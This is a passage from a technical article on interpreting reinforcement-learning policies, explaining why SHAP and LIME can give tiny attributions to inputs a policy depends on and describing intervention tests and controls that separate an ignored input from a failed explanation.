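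This guarantee is quite loose. For the lander, with eight inputs and an average of 0.001, it allows a mean squared difference of 0.064, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.25, or a quarter of the range. To guarantee a typical difference of 0.01, the average would have to be below about 0.0000016. For the Ant robot the limit is 0.73, which is uninformative because even a constant output of 0.5 never has a squared difference above 0.25. The actual difference may be far smaller, but a SHAP value of 0.001 doesn't prove that it is.

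The difference is also an average over shuffled states, most of which may be impossible for a real robot. If real states are only a small fraction of these, the function without the input could be wrong in every real state and still have a low average error. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra error term, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly. The authors stress that there are better ways to select inputs, and that they wanted to find out when a common practice is safe.

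### Feedback that keeps the output small

A controller may also produce tiny attributions because it is good at its job. Suppose a robot's lean, in radians, has an error $e_t$ from upright, and the motor command $u_t$ can vary between −1 and 1. Without control the error grows by 10% per step, and small random disturbances $w_t$ with a standard deviation of 0.0002 are added at each step:

$$e_{t+1}=1.1\,e_t+0.02\,u_t+w_t,\qquad u_t=-50\,e_t .$$

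Substituting the command gives $e_{t+1}=0.1\,e_t+w_t$. The controller removes 90% of the error at each step, so the standard deviation of the error stays at about 0.0002. The command is linear in the error, and the error averages zero, so the SHAP value of the error is $-50\,e_t$. Its magnitude is typically about 0.01, or 1% of the motor's maximum command.

The robot needs its lean sensor to stay upright, but an engineer who sees only attributions of about 0.01, on a motor command that can go up to 1, might conclude that it barely uses the sensor. If the sensor always read zero, the average error, the command would always be zero. The error would keep growing, and after 80 steps it would typically be about 0.9 radians (51 degrees), so the robot would have fallen over.

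The bound from additivity holds here. The command is nearly constant in the recorded states, but only because the controller reacts so strongly to its input, the error, that the error stays near zero. If a push moved the error to 0.02, the command and the attribution would both be −1.

LIME gives a coefficient of −50 if the error is in radians, which makes the strong response obvious. If the software first divides the error by its standard deviation, the coefficient is −0.01 and looks as negligible as the SHAP value.

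Something like this may have contributed to the Hopper results, in which the return collapsed whichever of the 11 inputs was missing and the SHAP importances didn't predict the losses. The agent's own corrections may have kept some of the low-importance inputs within a narrow range. This is a conjecture, and Hopper differs from the example in that it runs at full speed and its importances varied widely instead of all being tiny. Testing the idea would require comparing each input's importance with how far the input moves when the agent's corrections stop.

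### Credit split among many inputs

SHAP divides a fixed total, so attributions get smaller when more inputs share it. Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members that decides by simple majority. Two parties have 49 members each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, but no party has one alone, so each party's Shapley value is 1/3.

The same parliament gives very different values if the players are the 100 members, voting independently. Their roles are identical, so each gets 0.01. These values add up to 0.49 for each large party and 0.02 for the small one, which gets 0.33 when it votes as a block. The size of an attribution therefore depends on what counts as one input, and adding up individual values isn't generally the same as treating a group as a single player.

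This problem is extreme for Atari agents. They usually receive the last four images stacked together, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. An object that covers 50 pixels in each image's frame may therefore have its attribution split among up to 200 pixels. If the object's presence raises the probability of an action by 0.4 and this is split equally among all 200, each pixel's attribution is 0.002.

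The split is even more misleading when pixels are redundant. Suppose an agent jumps if at least one of 100 pixels is lit, all 100 are lit now, and none are lit in the background state. Whichever pixel SHAP reveals first raises the probability of a jump from 0 to 1, and the other 99 add nothing. Each pixel comes first in 1% of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 0.01, even though any one of them could trigger the jump alone.

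Duplicated inputs don't always share credit. When the gripper used only one of its two contact sensors, marginal replacement gave all the credit to that sensor, and only conditional replacement split it between the two.

Stacked images can also make attributions larger. Suppose a policy responds to a ball's speed, which it computes as 0.1 times the ball's current position $x_t$ minus its previous position $x_{t-1}$, or $0.1(x_t - x_{t-1})$. If the ball moves from 49 to 50 and both positions average 30, the current position gets an attribution of $0.1(50-30)=2.0$ and the previous one gets $-0.1(49-30)=-1.9$. Only their sum, 0.1, describes the policy's response to the ball's speed. Treating the two positions as a group gives 0.1 directly.

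*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a separate linear attribution for each input can't represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and recommends assigning credit to groups instead. For a policy, natural groups are the four copies of a sensor reading or all the pixels of an object. With 20 groups and a largest attribution of 0.001, the bound from additivity shrinks to 0.02, which is far more informative than the bound for 28,224 separate pixels.

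### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy stores numbers from one step to the next and uses them along with the current observation, so an explanation of the current observation alone can miss nearly everything the policy does.

Take a policy with a single sensor reading $o_t$ and a memory $h_t$ that it also uses as its action:

$$h_t=0.99\,h_{t-1}+0.01\,o_t .$$

The sensor normally reads 0 but now rises to 1 and stays there. After 500 steps the action has risen from 0 to about 0.99, entirely because of the sensor. If SHAP replaces the current reading with its average of 0 and leaves the memory unchanged, the action changes by only 0.01. The sensor therefore gets an attribution of 0.01 at every step.

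The additivity bound still holds in each state, but it no longer shows that the output is nearly constant. The action is within 0.01 of the baseline output, but the baseline output depends on the memory and so has moved from 0 to 0.98.

An engineer can restore the comparison by treating the memory as part of the input. The attributions then add up to the full difference from a common baseline, but most of the credit goes to the memory, which in a network may be hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning. The alternative is to treat past sensor readings as inputs and rerun the policy over the whole period. In this example, the reading from $k$ steps ago gets an attribution of $0.01\times0.99^k$. None of the 500 values exceeds 0.01, but they add up to about 0.99.

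Another error occurs if the function that SHAP calls resets the memory each time, because every explanation then describes the policy at the start of an episode. In this example, the explained action would never exceed 0.01, whatever the agent was doing when the engineer recorded the state.

### Settings that produce zeros

The SHAP software can drop inputs before the final fit, much as LIME does. In KernelSHAP, the `l1_reg` setting controls this. According to Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, part of the documentation for another explanation package, 0 or False turns the selection off, and `num_features(10)` returns ten effects.

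The default for `l1_reg` has caused confusion. SHAP's 2024 documentation lists "auto" as the default but marks it as deprecated. According to a much earlier warning, shown in an example from the software library Contextual AI, the behaviour would change to `num_features(10)` from version 0.29. The setting still appears in SHAP's 2026 reference pages. Setting `l1_reg` to 0 explicitly and recording the software version is safest, especially if exact zeros matter.

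With a limit of ten inputs, at least 17 of the Ant robot's 27 attributions are zero. But the limit alone can't normally make all of them tiny, because the remaining ten must still add up to the full difference from the baseline. If each of the 27 inputs would have had an attribution of 0.02 without the limit, for a total of 0.54, the remaining ten average 0.054. The exception is a penalty so strong that it removes every input, which is easy to spot because the attributions no longer add up to the full difference.

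An input also gets an attribution of zero if its current value matches its value in every background state. For example, the lander's leg sensors read 0 while it is in the air. If the background states also come only from the air, replacing these readings changes nothing, and the zero attributions don't show how the policy would react to touching the ground.

The number of sampled subsets matters more for large inputs. According to the same 2024 documentation, the automatic setting evaluates $2n+2048$ samples. That is 2,064 for the lander, more than enough for all its 256 subsets. For 28,224 pixels it is 58,496, a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, so the individual values can be badly wrong even though their sum is right.

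SHAP may also use fewer background states than the engineer supplied. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, logs a message when this happens. Python hides "INFO"-level messages like this one by default, so users won't see it unless they change their logging settings.

### What the general theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) object to a clinical-trials study that took near-zero Shapley values to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. An engineer makes the same inference when dismissing a sensor because its attribution is tiny.

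The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the same property as SHAP's additivity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP satisfies both conditions, but LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Suppose someone uses one input's attribution in one state to decide whether the output reacts to small changes in that input. The test's sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting a reaction among all models that react, and its specificity is the lowest probability of correctly finding no reaction among all models that don't. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

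$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

for every such test. In the worst case, the test is no better than guessing.

The attribution also depends on the model's output far from the current state. Suppose a model has a single input, spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a current value of 0.1. The output is 0 when the input is between −0.1 and 0.3, and rises steeply to 1 on both sides. The average output is about 0.8, so the SHAP value is about −0.8, even though small changes in the input have no effect. The upright pendulum was the opposite case, with a SHAP value of zero where the torque reacted most strongly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that some model exists for every combination of local response and attribution.

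The theorem requires a continuous range of values around the state, some background data outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models rich enough to include the necessary piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of a reasonable size usually meet the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and a complete and linear method can recover their slopes.

A worst case may be rare among trained networks, so the paper also includes experiments on ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. These tested whether attributions revealed how the output responded when one input changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the networks were reinforcement-learning policies, and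 the test somewhat favours LIME because it involves only small changes to the input.

The theorem is a strong reason not to draw conclusions from one tiny attribution in one state. It doesn't contradict the bound from additivity, which concerns the output's level, not its response to a small change. It also doesn't show that tiny values over many states are uninformative. With a single input, for example, a SHAP value of zero in every state means the output is constant over those states.

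In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) instead use logic to define relevance. They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of inputs that guarantees the decision. A set is irreducible if removing any member breaks the guarantee. They then look for decisions in which Shapley values contradict this classification.

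One of their functions outputs $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. In the state $(1,0,1)$, the first two inputs guarantee an output of 0, so the third is irrelevant. If all eight input combinations are equally likely, the baseline output is 0.5, and the Shapley values of the three inputs are −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125. The irrelevant third input's attribution is half as large in magnitude as that of $x_1$.

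The delivery robot is an example of the reverse error. When both sensors read 1, both are needed to guarantee the probability of 1/3, but each has a Shapley value of zero.

Later papers extended the argument. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of any number of yes-or-no inputs, irrelevant inputs can get more credit than relevant ones. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) concludes from many further counterexamples that Shapley values will necessarily mislead people for arbitrarily many classifiers. Arbitrarily many classifiers could still be a small share of all classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to future research how common such functions are, and trained policies might have few of these problems or many.

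### Replies from defenders of Shapley values

The best defense of the Shapley value in the switch example is that it compares the current input with all eight combinations. If nothing else is known, learning that $x_3=1$ raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.75, because the switch might be in the other position. The credit of 0.125 is correct for that comparison and would be wrong only as a measure of whether $x_3$ can change the output now. The same defense applies to the delivery robot, whose zeros are correct averages of two opposite effects. But accepting it means accepting that a tiny value doesn't show that an input has no effect, which is what matters here.

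Beechey and colleagues defend Shapley values by pointing out that no other way of dividing the same total meets all four conditions. But the conditions apply only after the user has chosen a function $v(C)$ for the value of each subset, and most of the disagreement is about that choice.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, offers a more practical defence. It reports that SHAP and other methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of the same model, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal. Agreement between methods is more reassuring when they find a strong effect than when they find none, because a saturated probability, for instance, makes both SHAP values and LIME coefficients small.

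The critics don't reject Shapley's formula altogether. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the errors arise because the calculation includes sets of inputs that it should leave out. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley values but computes them from a different function.

For a policy with discrete actions, such a function could be 1 if the known inputs guarantee the chosen action and 0 otherwise. In the switch example, the first two inputs would then get 0.5 each and the third would get 0. In Gridworld-A, the action north is guaranteed even when no inputs are known, so both coordinates would get 0. For any policy that takes more than one action, the values would add up to 1 in every state. With eight inputs, at least one would get 0.125 or more, so the values couldn't all be tiny.

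Irreducible sets are hard to compute because their guarantee has to hold for every possible value of the unknown inputs. This requires a proof that no combination of speeds and angles changes the network's choice, which average outputs over a background set can't provide. Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a measure of importance based on listing all the irreducible sets, and expected it to be hard to compute for complex models.

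## Tests that separate an ignored input from a failed explanation

An engineer who finds only tiny attributions can do much of the checking with data the agent has already produced. The tests below start with the recorded outputs, then repeat the explanation under other settings, and finally run the agent on false inputs. This last step takes the most work but gives the strongest evidence.

### The recorded outputs

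The engineer should first measure how much the explained output varied over the recorded states, and count how many different actions the agent took.

| Explained output | Actions taken | Likely reason for tiny attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | One | The policy doesn't respond in these states, or its output is saturated |
| Nearly constant | Several | The engineer explained the wrong output, or one on a very small scale |
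| Varies widely | One or several | With SHAP, an error or a very large number of inputs; with LIME, a poor local fit |

The A2C agent that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in every recorded state, so it belongs in the first row. Its SHAP values were negligible. In the caption of their SHAP chart, Qian and colleagues tell readers to note the axis scale, which is good advice because plotting software often stretches the axis until negligible bars look tall.

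A single-action policy also distorts other measures. A copy of this agent that always outputs that one action would agree with it 100% of the time without using the image.

### Sums and fit

KernelSHAP forces its values to have the correct sum for whatever function the engineer passes to it, so checking the sum is only useful if the explained output comes from the agent's own log. For example, many agents rescale their observations before the network receives them. If the engineer's script skips that step, SHAP explains the network's response to badly scaled numbers, and the values still add up. Comparing the script's output with the logged output reveals the mistake.

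For LIME, the engineer should check that the surrogate fits better than a constant, which means a weighted $R^2$ clearly above 0. If all the sampled outputs are identical, LIME may have changed the state too little, as with the warehouse robot.

### Repeating the explanation

If the sums and the fit are in order, the next step is to repeat the explanation with one thing changed at a time.

1. Explain the logits, or a continuous action before the software limits it to its range. A network may ask for a torque of 3 in one state and 5 in another, but if the motor's limit is 1, the executed torque is the same. If the attributions grow, the limit or a saturated softmax was hiding the dependence.
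2. Explain every action separately. If the attributions are large for some other action, the policy does use its inputs.
3. Change the background data, for instance by adding states from earlier versions of the agent. If the attributions grow, the old background states were too similar to the states being explained.
4. Explain states from disturbed starts, such as a robot that somebody has just pushed. If the attributions grow, the policy responds to its inputs, but the original episodes gave it little to respond to.

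The disturbances should be ones that could really happen, since a large attribution far outside the training data may have no practical importance.

### Replacing all the inputs at once

None of these tests shows whether the agent's performance depends on its inputs. To test this, the engineer has to run the agent on false inputs, and it is best to start by replacing all of them. One way is to record an episode, start a new one from a different state, and at each step give the policy the complete observation recorded at the same step of the first episode.

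If the policy has no memory, its output is then the output for the recorded state, which is already in the log. The change in action adds nothing to the first test, but the change in return shows whether the agent needs information about its current situation. Engelhardt and colleagues also plotted the return of an agent that acts at random, which is a useful reference for how much return an agent has lost.

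There are three reasons to replace the whole observation first. Inputs can be redundant, and Engelhardt's agents often failed when they lost several inputs at once, even though losing each one alone had seemed harmless. A complete observation is also the kind of combination the network encountered in training, whereas a mixture of two observations may be impossible. Finally, replacing everything takes one test, while replacing the Ant robot's inputs singly and in pairs takes hundreds.

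If the return collapses when the agent receives false observations, the agent relies on its inputs, however small the attributions are. If the return stays high, that is weaker evidence that the agent ignores its inputs. In a deterministic game with a fixed start, for example, the false observations would be identical to the real ones.

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, ran a similar test on a physical system. Their agent rotates a cylinder in flowing water to increase or reduce the drag on it. They recorded its actions and replayed each sequence five times without any observations. They also trained agents that observed the drag and the motor's speed but had no measurements of the flow. Each figure comes from 10 training runs.

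| Condition | Increase in drag | Reduction in drag |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with flow measurements | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| Its recorded actions, replayed | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Agent trained without flow measurements | 1.8% | 31.4% |

The replays did almost as well as the agent, so live feedback added little under these conditions. The policy may still respond to its observations, and Terpin and D'Andrea warn that similar averages don't prove feedback plays no role. They also let the water settle for a minute before each trial, which made the starting conditions similar.

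The last row shows how retraining can mislead. Without flow measurements, no agent learned to increase the drag by much, even though replaying actions does so without any measurements. An input can be essential for learning a behaviour but almost unnecessary for carrying it out. If an agent retrained without some input fails, this doesn't show that the original agent still relies on that input.

### Groups and single inputs

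When the return does fall, the engineer can narrow down the cause by replacing groups of inputs, and then single inputs. Sensors that measure the same thing belong in one group, and their replacement values should come from the same recorded state so that they still agree. For both groups and single inputs, the change in action is informative even without running the agent, because the altered states are not in the log.

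Impossible combinations of inputs can make these results misleading. For the gripper whose torque depends on the difference between its two sensors, replacing one reading can produce a large torque that never occurs while both sensors work. This shows that the policy's output depends on the reading as a mathematical function, but not that the gripper's normal behaviour relies on it.

To avoid this, the engineer can take the new value from a recorded state in which the other inputs are nearly the same. If the input never varies in such states, no realistic replacement can isolate its effect, and only the result for the group is meaningful.

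The result also depends on what replaces the input's value. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses two methods. Pruning sets all the weights leading out of an input to zero, which has the same effect as feeding the network a zero. Permutation shuffles the input's values among the observations. If the input were blood pressure in its usual units, pruning would give the network a value that no living patient has. Permutation would use real values but might pair one patient's blood pressure with another patient's other measurements.

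It is also easy to misread a score based on replacement. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with their averages and calculates

$$F=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon},$$

where $x'$ is the altered input and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The paper describes a score near 1 as a sign that the prediction changed noticeably, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't change at all. The paper does point out that a very confident model gets scores near 1 even when the inputs are important, which makes the score uninformative. For a saturated policy, the engineer should therefore record the change in the logits too.

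### Early and recent tests by intervention

For years, researchers rarely tested the conclusions they drew from explanations of agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of their own on A2C agents, using versions of Atari games that let them change the game itself instead of painting over pixels. In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. They reset the score at intervals, set it to random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They took 50 samples and followed each for 1,000 steps.

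The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score followed a similar pattern each time. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The saliency maps therefore gave hardly any indication of how much a false score would reduce the agent's reward.

In the same game, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. When Atrey's group moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for all five (−0.063 to 0.039). They recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, not to confirm them.

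They also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the player closer to one enemy also changes the player's distance from the others.

SHAP had mixed results in a similar test outside reinforcement learning. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlations between SHAP importance and the size of the effect were statistically significant but weak (0.256 for one kind of predictor and 0.279 for another), and SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effect.

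### Controls with known answers

When a test finds no effect, the engineer needs to know whether it would have detected a real one. Controls with known answers can show this.

One control is to add an input of pure noise. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) adds irrelevant features to the inputs of language models and checks that these features get attributions close to zero. It uses only cases in which the added features don't affect the model's output, because otherwise a non-zero attribution could be correct.

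An engineer can guarantee that a policy ignores a noise input by wrapping the network in a function that accepts the noise and discards it before running the network. With marginal replacement, any attribution the noise receives is an estimation error. If the real inputs get attributions no larger than the noise does, their attributions are indistinguishable from zero. With few inputs, KernelSHAP can try every subset and will give the noise exactly zero, so this control is more useful for LIME and for policies with many inputs.

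Training a new agent with a noise input is a different test. The agent's network may give the noise some weight, in which case a small attribution to the noise is accurate.

Training an agent without observations shows how much the task requires them. *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (2018) trains a "blind" agent that always receives the same image. In a straight, narrow corridor that leads to the target, a blind agent should do nearly as well as a sighted one. *Lights out* (2023) trains agents with memory to cross small mazes while their observations are masked. These agents could find the best path even over many masked steps, though results varied a lot between training runs. If a blind agent matches the original agent's return, it is plausible that the original ignores its inputs. If the blind agent fails,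 the original may still have learned a fixed sequence of actions, as the replays in the water channel show.

An engineer can test the explanation software on a hand-written policy, such as a rule that fires a lander's main engine whenever vertical velocity is below −0.2, using the same script. With marginal replacement, the seven other inputs must get zero attribution. With conditional replacement, the correct values are harder to know because correlated inputs may share the credit. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) uses data generated from known distributions, so the correct conditional values can be calculated.

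The engineer can also build a small dependence into the trained policy, for example by adding 0.01 times one input to the explained output. By linearity, that input's marginal SHAP value must change by 0.01 times the input's value minus its background average, and the other inputs' SHAP values must stay the same, apart from sampling error. If the change isn't visible in the chart, real effects of that size won't be visible either.

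Adding a distraction to the task is a harder way to build a control. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent has to pick up a ball of a given colour in a room where an irrelevant red box is next to the right ball, next to a wrong one, or absent. Agents based on decision trees did better than neural networks in all three cases. In SHAP explanations of the logit for picking up the target, the tree-based agents had the largest positive values for the target itself, while the neural networks depended heavily on the squares around it. This fits the paper's interpretation that the networks had learned a spurious correlation. The box is irrelevant to the task, but a policy may still respond to it, so a non-zero attribution for the box wouldn't necessarily be a mistake.

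### Networks with random weights

Another control replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the agent learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this check necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be uninformative.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the check to four DQN agents and five methods, including LIME. They randomised the network layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and compared the resulting maps with those for the trained network in 1,000 states of each game. LIME passed on two of three similarity measures. On the third, which compares edges in the images, its maps for trained and random networks looked very similar. Huber and colleagues think this is probably because LIME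 divides the image into the same patches for both networks, so the patch borders create the same edges.

They also tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the agent's output. They started with a completely altered image, restored the pixels in order of importance, 84 at a time, and measured how quickly the output recovered. They used random maps as a baseline. The figures below are for the advantage (the value of the chosen action relative to that of the state), and higher is better.

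| Game | Altered pixels | Random map | Best of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black | 0.06 | 1.70 |
| Frostbite | Random colours | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Space Invaders | Random colours | 0.89 | 0.87 |

With random colours as the replacement values, no method beat a random map in Frostbite or Space Invaders, although the differences were tiny compared with the variation between states. Some methods did better when the maps were drawn using a different way of altering the pixels. A poor result in such a test can therefore come from the replacement values rather than the explanation.

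*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) tested gradient-based attributions, not SHAP or LIME, on policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. Altering the customer with the highest attribution changed the policy's next action in 47% to 49% of steps, depending on the type of network, but in only 12% to 27% of steps in copies with random weights. The attributions therefore reflect something the policies learned, though the 27% rate for one type of network suggests that part of the effect comes from the architecture.

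Passing such tests doesn't show which explanation is correct. Afifi's three attribution methods changed the action about equally often, but they ranked different kinds of constraint as most important.

When attributions are tiny, the engineer should compare their pattern as well as their size, because a random network may give nearly equal probabilities to all actions, and its attributions can then be tiny too.

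### A worked example with three policies

In this invented example, a fan, a delivery cart and a balancing robot each have a trained policy that sets a motor command $u$ between −1 and 1. Each policy receives two readings of the same quantity, plus the battery charge, which it ignores.

$$u_{\text{fan}}=\tanh\bigl(0.549+0.00133(t_1+t_2)\bigr)$$

$$u_{\text{cart}}=\tanh\Bigl(\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}-2\Bigr)$$

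$$u_{\text{robot}}=\tanh(-25e_1-25e_2)$$

The fan's readings $t_1$ and $t_2$ give the temperature's difference from its average, in units of 3 °C, and are either both −1 or both 1. The cart's readings $d_1$ and $d_2$ give the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is 5 or 7 metres equally often. The robot's readings $e_1$ and $e_2$ give its lean in radians. As in the earlier balancing example, the lean would grow by 10% per step without control, and each step adds 0.02 times the command and a random disturbance, here with a standard deviation of 0.00005.

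With marginal replacement, the battery gets an attribution of zero in all three cases, and each of the other sensors gets a mean absolute attribution of about 0.001. All the sums are correct, and LIME's surrogates fit well if the samples are close to the explained state. The other tests give these results:

| Test | Fan | Cart | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average command | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the command | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
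| Mean absolute attribution per sensor, before the tanh | 0.0013 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Disturbed start | 30 °C hotter than average | Obstacle at 1 m | Lean of 0.01 radians |
| Attribution per sensor after the disturbance | 0.01 | −0.88 | −0.23 |
| Typical change in command with all inputs replaced | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Result with all inputs replaced | No change | No change on a clear road | Falls after about 90 steps |
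| Result with one sensor replaced | No change | No change on a clear road | Stays upright |

The standard deviations don't distinguish the three policies. The cart's average command is almost at the limit of 1, which suggests that it is saturated. Explaining the value before the tanh instead makes the attributions about 400 times larger, which confirms the saturation. With an obstacle at 1 metre, the command changes to −0.76 and the cart backs away. If the engineer replaces the cart's readings with those from a clear road, the cart drives into the obstacle.

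The robot's attributions stay tiny even before the tanh, because its lean is almost zero in every recorded state. A small push reveals its dependence on lean, and so does replacing all the inputs while the robot runs. Replacing them changes its command by only about 0.004, which would round to zero in many charts, but the commands no longer correct the robot's actual lean. Replacing only one lean sensor would not have revealed the dependence, because the other sensor still reduces the lean by 40% per step, which is enough to keep the robot upright.

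Of the three, only the fan practically ignores its sensors. Its command rises only from 0.50 to 0.52 even when the room is 30 °C hotter than average, and replacing its inputs has no noticeable effect on how it runs. The policy still depends slightly on temperature, but a fixed command of 0.50 would work as well over any temperature range the fan is likely to encounter.
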